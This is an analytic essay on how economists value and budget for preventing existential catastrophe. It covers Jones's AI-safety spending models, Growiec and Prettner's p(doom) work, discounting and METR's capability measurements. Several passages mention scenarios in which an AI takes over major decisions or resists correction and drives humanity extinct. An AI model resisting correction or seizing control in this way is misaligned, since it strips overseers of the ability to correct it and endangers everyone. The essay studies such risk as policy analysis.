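In all the examples of economic collapse, an extra dollar is valuable because somebody is left to spend it, but extinction leaves nobody. If the 0.1 percent chance of consumption falling to 1 percent of normal is instead a chance of extinction, expected marginal utility falls from 11 to 0.999. Money set aside for the future is then slightly less valuable than it would be with no risk.

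Weitzman's consumption floor obscures this difference. He labels it D, for "death", but when consumption falls below it, he still values an extra dollar as highly as he does at the floor. That is reasonable if the survivors are close to starvation, but not if no one is left alive.

Preventing extinction is worth a great deal because people value being alive, and the usual utility function leaves that value out. With η at 2, wellbeing is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. If extinction scores zero, it looks like an improvement. To correct this, the planner has to add a constant:

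$$u(c) = b - \frac{1}{c}$$

The constant b doesn't affect the value of an extra dollar, so with a fixed population it doesn't affect the Ramsey rule or the social cost of carbon. Climate economists can therefore debate both without choosing a value for b. But b largely determines how bad extinction is. If the VSL is 100 times yearly consumption, b is 101, and people would give up about 9 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 0.1 percent chance of dying together that year. If the VSL is 1,000 times yearly consumption, they would give up 50 percent. Both amounts are finite, and they depend on the value placed on life rather than on how poor the survivors might be.

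Weitzman made a rough estimate of this kind for Americans in 2011. With a VSL of $10 million and income of $50,000 a year, a life is worth 200 years of income. He put the chance of at least 10°C of warming at about 5 percent if greenhouse gases reach 800 parts per million. If that much warming meant human extinction, eliminating the 5 percent chance would be worth ten years of income per person. He warned that the calculation has serious flaws. The harm would be centuries away, which lowers the figure, but human extinction may be worse than the same number of individual deaths.

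These estimates value only the deaths of people alive at the time. On the total view, the planner also counts the people who would have lived later. If humanity would otherwise continue at a constant level of wellbeing, the discounted value of its future is about 1,000 years' worth of that wellbeing at a δ of 0.1 percent, but only 33 years' worth at 3 percent, so the dispute about δ remains important. The loss is infinite only if δ is zero and humanity would otherwise last forever.

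Population also matters in disasters that leave survivors. Millner points out that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge outcomes by average wellbeing. On that view, losing half of humanity is no loss in itself if the other half are just as well off. He prefers a rule under which adding a person improves the world only if that person's wellbeing is above a set level. This rule accounts for changes in population and gives catastrophes less weight than the usual method does.

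### When marginal prices fail

The social cost of carbon and the VSL are marginal prices, which economists calculate for small changes. Applying one to a large loss can understate or overstate the loss. Suppose consumption falls to 1 percent of normal for a year, with η at 2. The planner has to compare total wellbeing with and without the collapse, which gives a loss of 1/0.01 − 1, or 99, in units of a normal year's consumption. Counting the missing dollars at their normal value gives 0.99, which is a hundred times too small, while counting them all at their value after the collapse gives 9,900, which is a hundred times too large.

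The planner can put a price on small changes in the probability of even a very large loss. Reducing the chance of this collapse by 0.01 percentage points is worth 0.0001 × 99, or about 1 percent of a year's consumption. The planner can use that price to compare modest safety projects, but can't scale it up in proportion for a large programme, because people become poorer as they pay. Removing a full percentage point of risk would be worth 50 percent of a year's consumption, whereas multiplying the small price by 100 gives about 99 percent.

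## How much economic models say to spend on AI risk

Economists who estimate how much to spend on AI safety mostly start from the value of a statistical life and treat an AI catastrophe as a chance that everyone dies. Jones does this for the United States. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. The sum is large because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty. People can spread the payment out, so if the danger arrives once in the next ten to twenty years, they would pay between 5 and 10 percent of their income a year.

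That amount is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. To set a budget, a planner also needs to know how much each dollar reduces the risk.

### Jones's model

The planner in Jones's model acts for a typical American and, in the main case, gives no weight to future generations. During the T years before the danger, the planner divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. A catastrophe then kills everyone with probability P(x). If it doesn't happen, people live out the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The planner chooses x to maximise

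$$u(c) + \big(1-P(x)\big)\,\beta V, \qquad c + x = y$$

where β discounts the future at about 1 percent a year. At the best budget, the wellbeing people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the expected wellbeing that dollar saves:

$$u'(c) = -P'(x)\,\beta V$$

Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \varepsilon \times P \times v$$

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones puts v at 180, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1 percent and an ε of 0.01, the product is 1.8 percent, which Jones offers as a low estimate.

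For a full solution he needs a curve that links spending to risk. His assumption amounts to

$$P = P_0\left[1-\varphi+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

P₀ is the risk without any safety spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. ξ is the fraction of this removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the main case, P₀ is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to about 0.63 percent, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5 percent.

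The table gives Jones's results when he changes one input at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
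| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the probability of catastrophe has the same effect on the budget as halving the value of life, because the model only uses their product. If safety spending does little, the planner buys less of it, but if it works very well, a smaller budget is enough. The best budget is therefore lower when effectiveness is very low or very high (7.2 and 12.5 percent) than when it is moderate.

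In the last row, the planner also counts a future population as large as today's and values each of those lives twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples what is at stake and nearly doubles the budget. This planner's concern for the future is very limited, since a planner who took the total view would count every later generation too.

Jones keeps the discount rate at 1 percent throughout. Raising it to 7 percent would reduce the value of a loss ten years away by 44 percent, slightly less than halving the value of life would. The probability of catastrophe matters more because people disagree about it much more widely. With an initial risk of 0.1 percent, the best budget in the model is zero.

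Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The optimal budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs, it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

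### Checking the budget against the value of life

These percentages appear too high for the risks Jones assumes. In the main case, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The programme therefore costs about four times the value of the lives it saves. Even eliminating all the risk that spending can remove would be worth only $50,000 per person.

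The probable cause is a mismatch of units. The spending curve measures income in ten-year units, because the planner spends throughout the period. But the 180 in the formula is measured in single years of consumption, and in ten-year units it would be 18. Correcting this changes the budget as much as making the risk ten times smaller would. The optimal safety spending in the main case is then zero, and Jones's 15.8 percent becomes the right answer for an initial risk of 10 percent. For a risk of 5 percent, the answer is 8.3 percent of GDP. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well.

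Jones's conclusion still holds for people who put the risk that high, as many AI researchers do. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But the correction undermines his claim that a 1 percent risk is enough, unless safety spending works better than he assumes.

A simpler test doesn't need the spending curve. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion, slightly more than 1 percent of US GDP. In a 2025 talk, Jones called a smaller budget of $100 billion "straightforward to justify". It would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. In his main case, the curve implies that $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.001 percentage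 points. But that curve assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth, and a planner who funds the best projects first could do much better.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an earlier paper, examines whether to use AI at all. It supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six years' consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. The AI is worth using at first, because the 10 percent gain is larger. As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

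The stopping point depends heavily on η. When η is 1, which economists call log utility, the relative value of life rises so slowly that people should stop only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. When η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4 percent. When η is 3, they should accept a total risk of only about 2 percent. If the danger is instead 2 percent a year, they should never start, because the cost of that risk is already 12 percent of consumption.

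In the paper's second model, the catastrophe can happen only once, when people first switch the AI on. If they survive, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, and AI may also halve the death rate by curing diseases. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

| η | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

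With η at 2 or more, extra consumption soon adds little to wellbeing. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe would rise only to 7.1 percent with η at 2 and 2.6 percent with η at 3. The value of longer lives isn't limited in this way. Someone who cares only about their own survival will accept a higher risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a lower risk of dying of cancer.

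A lower discount rate can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones considers infinite wealth with η at 2 and lowers the discount rate, net of the birth rate, from 1 to −0.45 percent. If death rates stay the same, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent, because a more patient planner places more value on the future that could be lost. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. The birth rate stays the same in this model, so when people live longer, the population also grows permanently faster, and a patient planner who counts everybody gives that growth enormous weight.

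In both models, the choice is between using the AI as it is and doing without it. Jones notes that safety work might lower the risk and that waiting for it could be better. A planner who can wait has less reason to accept a 29 percent chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives, since a safer AI could provide them later.

### Much lower limits from similar mathematics

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also weigh growth against extinction. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They compare a world in which humans stay in control and growth continues at 1.75 percent with one in which AI takes over all major decisions and growth rises to between 5 and 40 percent. The AI may have goals that lead to immediate human extinction, or it may start out with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, which leads to extinction later.

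With a discount rate of 3 percent, η at 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit rises to 45 percent if η is 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent if η is 2, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 percent.

Most of this difference comes from the value of being alive in each model. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which would put subsistence for an American at about a dollar a year. With η at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Weitzman's estimates for climate catastrophe similarly depended on a consumption floor that nobody can observe. A planner who trusts the usual value of a statistical life should put little weight on the 0.28 percent figure.

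The discount rate has a large effect when extinction comes later. Even if AI takeover were certain to end in extinction eventually, the planner with η at 1.5 would accept it as long as people first had 196 years of rapid growth. The planner would require 118 years at a discount rate of 5 percent and 613 years at 1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to eliminate the risk of extinction. With η at 1, they would give up 87.5 percent every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. If the risks were 1 percent immediately and another 1 percent after fifty years, they would give up about 25 percent. In these examples the sacrifice begins only when AI takes over, and consumption then grows by 30 percent a year, so someone who gave up 87.5 percent would be back to their original standard of living in about seven years.

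Growiec and Prettner conclude from these figures that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. But their model has no link between spending and risk, so the figures are limits on what safety could be worth rather than budgets. The figures also reflect what a much richer future world could pay, so they are a poor guide to what today's governments should spend before advanced AI arrives.

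### A case based on ordinary government rules

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the rules US agencies already use for road safety and pollution are enough to justify more spending. Their proposed programme covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

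Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. If Americans face the same risk as everyone else, the programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and that the benefits come only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the highest that US agencies had to use, the benefits are still worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of them go to Americans who are alive now, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if the government ignored everyone born later.

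They avoid arguing from the value of future generations for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be a terrible loss if those generations never existed. And anyone who does accept it would have to support extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject a government that did this. Both sides of the dispute about future people can therefore support a budget based on the lives of present people, though they would still disagree about whether to spend more.

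The calculation is weaker evidence about AI safety in particular. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme, and most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. Under the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-point estimate for the whole programme with a thought experiment, not data. They imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them.

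### Covid and asteroids as benchmarks

Jones supports his numbers with a comparison to Covid. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He argues that if AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. When he and two colleagues applied the value-of-life method to Covid, using a mortality rate of 0.44 percent, they found that people should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

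Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that the response to Covid shows what people would pay to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects every country, including those that paid nothing, so each government has a reason to leave the cost to others.

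Chevalier suggests asteroid defence as a closer comparison, since a large asteroid could also kill everyone and deflecting it would protect every country. She estimates that the United States spent at most about $3 billion on its recent programme, which included a successful 2022 test of changing an asteroid's path. Her rough guess is that the programme halved the risk of a devastating impact, which would save about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years. The cost per life saved would be about $750,000, a tenth of the value of life she takes from Jones. With a value of life that low, optimal spending in Jones's main case is zero, even without the correction for units.

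A low cost per life saved doesn't prove that people place such a low value on those lives. A person who pays $20 for a smoke alarm may well have been willing to pay $500. Chevalier's inference requires that the government could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to, and she acknowledges that this may be wrong. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. The low spending is better evidence of what governments are likely to do than of what they should do. It may show that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, which would also be a problem for AI safety.

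### What the money would buy

No study has measured how much existential risk a dollar of safety spending removes. Jones assumes, as a placeholder, that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk, and in his simulations he varies that fraction from 0 to 99 percent. The economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress drastically. If he is right, the main cost of safety is the lost benefit of AI, which a research budget doesn't include. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. A planner therefore can't choose the safety budget separately from the pace of AI, although Jones's model assumes that it can.

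The probability of catastrophe is also a matter of judgement. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect the surveys of AI researchers, including the wording of the questions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones's models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking whether it would have reasons to help them. Lowering the estimated risk because of such doubts does not always reduce the budget in proportion. With Jones's other assumptions and the corrected units, even the first dollar is worth spending only if the risk is above roughly 2.4 percent, so a modest change in someone's estimate can make the difference between a large programme and none.

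### What funders spend now

Philanthropists gave roughly $0.54 billion to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the main donors. Three organisations expect to give most of the 2026 total: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) $1 billion, Longview Philanthropy $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. The figures are best guesses, count some grants twice, and exclude government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, so the full total is probably several billion dollars.

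Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over 170 times the philanthropic total of $1.8 billion. Even if governments and companies spent five times as much as philanthropists, the combined total would be only about $11 billion. But philanthropic spending alone exceeds what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI, which was at most $10 billion over a decade, or an average of $1 billion a year. People who agree that cost-benefit analysis supports more safety spending can therefore have budgets in mind that differ by a factor of several hundred.

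The low end of this range is much easier to defend. A year of philanthropic giving at the 2026 level pays for itself if it lowers the risk to Americans by about 1 in 2 million, which few people who take the danger seriously would think impossible. A year of spending at 1 percent of GDP would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 11,000, and nobody knows whether there are enough good projects to achieve that. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could raise money for safety research, but raising the money would not resolve this uncertainty.

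These totals don't settle when to spend the money. Jones's budget is 16.9 percent of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2 percent if it is twenty years away. The yearly share is higher in the five-year case only because there are fewer years to spend in, and the total is less than half as large, so the difference is not an argument for spending early. Within either period, Jones's model gives no basis for choosing one schedule over another.

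## How discounting works when the danger is near and possibly fatal

The choice between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's matters so much because most climate damage is far in the future. Raising the rate from 1 to 5 percent reduces the present value of a $1,000 loss a hundred years from now from $370 to $7.60, a factor of about 49. For a loss ten years from now, the same change reduces it from $905 to $614, a factor of about 1.5. A planner who expects advanced AI within a decade can therefore use the wrong rate and still get a roughly correct value for a loss of a given size. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe matters more, because estimates of it differ by far more than a factor of 1.5.

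Not everyone expects advanced AI that soon. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts of when AI will do every economically valuable task better than people. The dates range from 2027 to 2047, and the latest comes from a survey of AI researchers. In April 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2032. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent lowers the present value of a loss in 2032 by about a fifth, and of a loss in 2047 by more than half.

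### How near the danger might be

The research nonprofit METR publishes some of the best evidence on the pace of AI progress. It measures a model's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

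The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

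METR staff also spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up depends on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers.

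Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep speeding up, because researchers could still run short of computing power for experiments.

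All of this concerns what AI can do, but a safety planner needs to know the hazard rate, and capability can be a poor guide to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, though METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The length of a model's time horizon does not prove that the model is safe or dangerous.

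AI may also be improving more slowly on other work than on checkable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, although the newest models had improved from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year.

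The evidence is a good reason to take dates within the next ten years seriously, but it isn't enough to determine which year to expect or how likely a catastrophe would then be. A planner who accepts a horizon of ten years or less still has to deal with discounting in other parts of the calculation.

### What survival is worth

The ten-year comparison treats the loss as a fixed sum. An existential catastrophe also takes away all the years that would have followed, and many of those are as remote as anything in climate economics. If humanity would otherwise continue indefinitely with constant wellbeing of u a year, its future is worth

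$$V = \frac{u}{\delta}$$

Preventing an immediate extinction is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing at a δ of 0.1 percent and 67 years at 1.5 percent, a 15-fold difference. If the extinction would happen ten years from now, the values are 990 and 57 years, so the gap widens only to 17-fold. Nearly all of the gap comes from how the two rates discount the years after the extinction date.

The disagreement over δ almost disappears for a planner who counts only people alive today. If they have forty years left on average, those years are worth about 39 years of present wellbeing at a δ of 0.1 percent and 30 years at 1.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, counting every future generation raises the stakes only from 30 to 67 years, so a planner who takes the total view at that rate is closer to this position than to Stern's. Future generations dominate the decision only if the planner both takes the total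 view and uses a very low δ.

A 15-fold difference in stakes would change the best budget by less than a factor of 15, because each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. When Jones tripled the stakes in his model, the best budget nearly doubled. δ can still determine whether the best programme is modest or very large, however soon AI arrives.

### Faster growth and higher interest rates

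The Ramsey rule adds ηg to the discount rate, so an AI boom that raises growth (g) could make the rate much higher. Suppose δ is 1 percent and η is 2. With growth of 2 percent a year, the discount rate is about 5 percent, and $1,000 ten years from now is worth $609 today. With growth of 11 percent, the rate is about 24 percent, and the same $1,000 is worth $112.

But this rate applies to dollars, and people will pay more dollars to stay alive as they get richer. In Jones's work on AI and growth, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption for an American today. After ten years of 11 percent growth, people would be 2.8 times as rich, and with η at 2, a year of life would be worth about 54 years of today's consumption. Discounting that at 24 percent a year gives a present value of 6.0 years of consumption. With no growth, the present value would be 5.4 years.

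Growth raises the discount rate and the value of life by almost the same factor, so the two effects nearly cancel. A planner who used the 24 percent discount rate but kept today's value of a statistical life would undervalue survival by a factor of about nine.

Economists have looked for signs of such growth in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people should be less willing to save if they expect an AI boom, because they will need the money less later, or human extinction, because they may not be there to spend it. In either case, lenders would demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when they first made this argument in a forum post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating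 it.

Later evidence makes the inference harder. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. So investors do seem to react to AI progress, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted.

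In a simple model, this means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It isn't obvious why faster AI progress would lower either expected growth or the chance of an extreme outcome.

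One alternative is that AI's gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less and so save more. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this kind (abstract reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, so a low bond yield is weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

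Maresca's result would revive the old argument over which market rate to use. At Weitzman's historical returns of 1 and 7 percent, $1,000 ten years from now is worth $905 or $508 today. At zero and 20 percent, it is worth $1,000 or $162. Estimates of what money only a decade away is worth today could then differ sixfold, even if no one disputed the ethics.

### The danger as part of the discount rate

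People may also discount the future because they doubt that anyone will be there. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, conclude that this makes a more dangerous world less willing to protect itself. In their model, nobody has any pure time preference, but humanity faces the same chance M of extinction every year. People benefit from consumption t years from now only if humanity survives every year until then, so a planner multiplies its value by

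$$(1-M)^t$$

Wellbeing fifty years from now counts for 61 percent as much as wellbeing today if M is 1 percent, but only half a percent as much if M is 10 percent.

The chance of one's own death has a weaker effect than the chance of extinction, except on a purely selfish person, who discounts equally for both because either would end their consumption. Someone who cares about descendants as much as themselves can regard each birth as making up for a death. If the population is constant, only M remains in their discount rate, since having children is no protection against everyone dying together. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. They suggest this as one reason why governments neglect such risks.

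Adding a permanent hazard rate h to the formula for the value of the future gives

$$V = \frac{u}{\delta + h}$$

The table uses a δ of 1 percent and shows what different reductions in the hazard are worth.

| Change in the permanent yearly hazard | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 50u | 66.7u | 16.7u |
| 10% to 9.5% | 9.1u | 9.5u | 0.43u |
| 10% to 5% | 9.1u | 16.7u | 7.6u |
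| 1% to zero | 50u | 100u | 50u |
| 10% to zero | 9.1u | 100u | 90.9u |

Cutting the annual extinction hazard by half a percentage point is worth almost 40 times as much when the hazard is 1 percent as when it is 10 percent. At 1 percent, humanity lasts about 100 years on average, and the cut doubles that to 200. At 10 percent, it lasts about 10 years, and the same cut adds only about six months.

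This supports the paradox for small cuts of a fixed size, but removing the whole danger is worth more when the danger is greater. Each half-point cut is worth more than the one before. The last, from 0.5 percent to zero, is worth 33u, over a third of the benefit of cutting the danger from 10 percent to zero. A planner who assessed the cuts one at a time could reject the first few and never reach the more valuable later ones. Martin and Pindyck found a similar problem in choosing between catastrophes.

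Growiec and Prettner allow for an exception of this kind. If people believe that a pause in AI development, or some line of safety research, will greatly reduce the risk, they will expect a longer future and become more patient. The table shows why the reduction would have to be large. A programme that cuts the hazard from 10 to 9.5 percent lowers the effective discount rate only from 11 to 10.5 percent, which would hardly make people more patient.

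Uncertainty about the hazard also weakens the paradox. Suppose a planner thinks hazards of 1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely, and a programme would remove half a percentage point in either case. Its expected benefit is 8.6u, nearly all of it from the 1 percent case. Weitzman reasoned the same way about uncertain discount rates, where the lowest rate dominates how the distant future is valued. Growiec and Prettner stress that beliefs about extinction risk are highly speculative, and few planners could therefore justify ruling out the lower hazard.

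A planner can also create the paradox by accident if they put a fixed 10 percent hazard into the discount rate and then use that rate to value safety research. The calculation then leaves out the research's main benefit, a lower hazard. Beard and Kaczmarek's rule avoids this by including only background risk in the rate.

### A danger that comes only once

The Paradox of Doom depends on the hazard being permanent, but AI might be dangerous only for a limited time. Growiec and Prettner themselves argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that an AI takeover would be irreversible, so developers would have to give the AI the right goals on the first critical try. If they succeeded and the AI's goals stayed good, the danger would be over.

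Suppose instead that a catastrophe can happen at only one moment, with probability P, and that humanity is safe afterwards. With δ at 1 percent, surviving that moment is worth 100u. Lowering P by one percentage point adds 1u, whether P falls from 50 to 49 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, so a greater danger no longer makes the same reduction less valuable. If the moment is ten years away, the gain is about 0.9u in both cases.

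In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which everyone knows the date of extinction. People lose everything after that date, but they know they will reach the years before it, so the risk of extinction disappears from the discount rate for those years. A one-time danger likewise lowers the value of the years after it without making anyone discount the years before it.

Real AI risk may fall between these cases, with a hazard that lasts for some years and then ends. If it lasts five years, cutting a yearly hazard of 1 percent by half a percentage point adds about 2.3u, and the same cut to a yearly hazard of 10 percent adds about 1.5u. The cut is still worth less in the more dangerous world, but by about a third rather than 97 percent, because people who survive the five years have a long future ahead of them in either world.

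The value of survival therefore depends heavily on whether the danger ends. An AI that starts out with good goals may lose them later, and other technologies may threaten humanity even if AI does not. If a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year remains after the AI danger has passed, survival is worth 50u instead of 100u. The rate of pure time preference also matters less. With that hazard, survival is worth 91u if δ is 0.1 percent and 40u if it is 1.5 percent, about a twofold difference instead of a 15-fold one. Even if two people agree on ethics and on the chance of an AI catastrophe, the one who expects humanity to reach lasting safety will value survival much more than the one who expects one dangerous century after another.

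### How much to spend and when to spend it

The example of a fund that earns 5 percent a year and can buy small, permanent reductions in the hazard shows which of these disagreements affect timing. If the fund waits a year, it can buy 5 percent more, but the reduction starts a year later and is useless if the catastrophe happens first. Waiting therefore reduces the benefit by a share roughly equal to δ + h, where h is the hazard. With δ at 1 percent, this loss is about 2 percent when the hazard is 1 percent and about 11 percent when the hazard is 10 percent. The 5 percent return exceeds only the smaller loss, so the fund should wait if the hazard is 1 percent but spend immediately if it is 10 percent.

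A high permanent hazard can thus reduce how much it is worth spending on a small cut in that hazard, while making it more urgent to spend whatever the fund has. Growiec and Prettner's paradox is about the amount to spend, so it does not imply that a safety fund should wait.

Pure time preference (δ) also affects how much to spend more than when to spend it. Raising δ from 0.1 to 1.5 percent can reduce the value of survival by a factor of 15, but that value multiplies the benefit of spending in either year, so it cancels when the fund compares this year with next. The two rates then differ only in how much they discount a one-year delay, by 1.4 percentage points. Two funders with Stern's and Nordhaus's views could want very different total budgets and still agree on whether to spend a given dollar now or next year.

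If a one-time danger has a known date, the fund should keep earning interest for as long as its money can still be useful. But nobody knows the date. If there is a 10 percent chance that the danger arrives next year, before the fund has spent anything, waiting a year loses about 10 percent of the expected benefit to gain 5 percent in interest. METR's findings matter most here, because evidence of faster progress makes an early arrival more likely. That would be a reason to spend sooner even if the findings didn't change a funder's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

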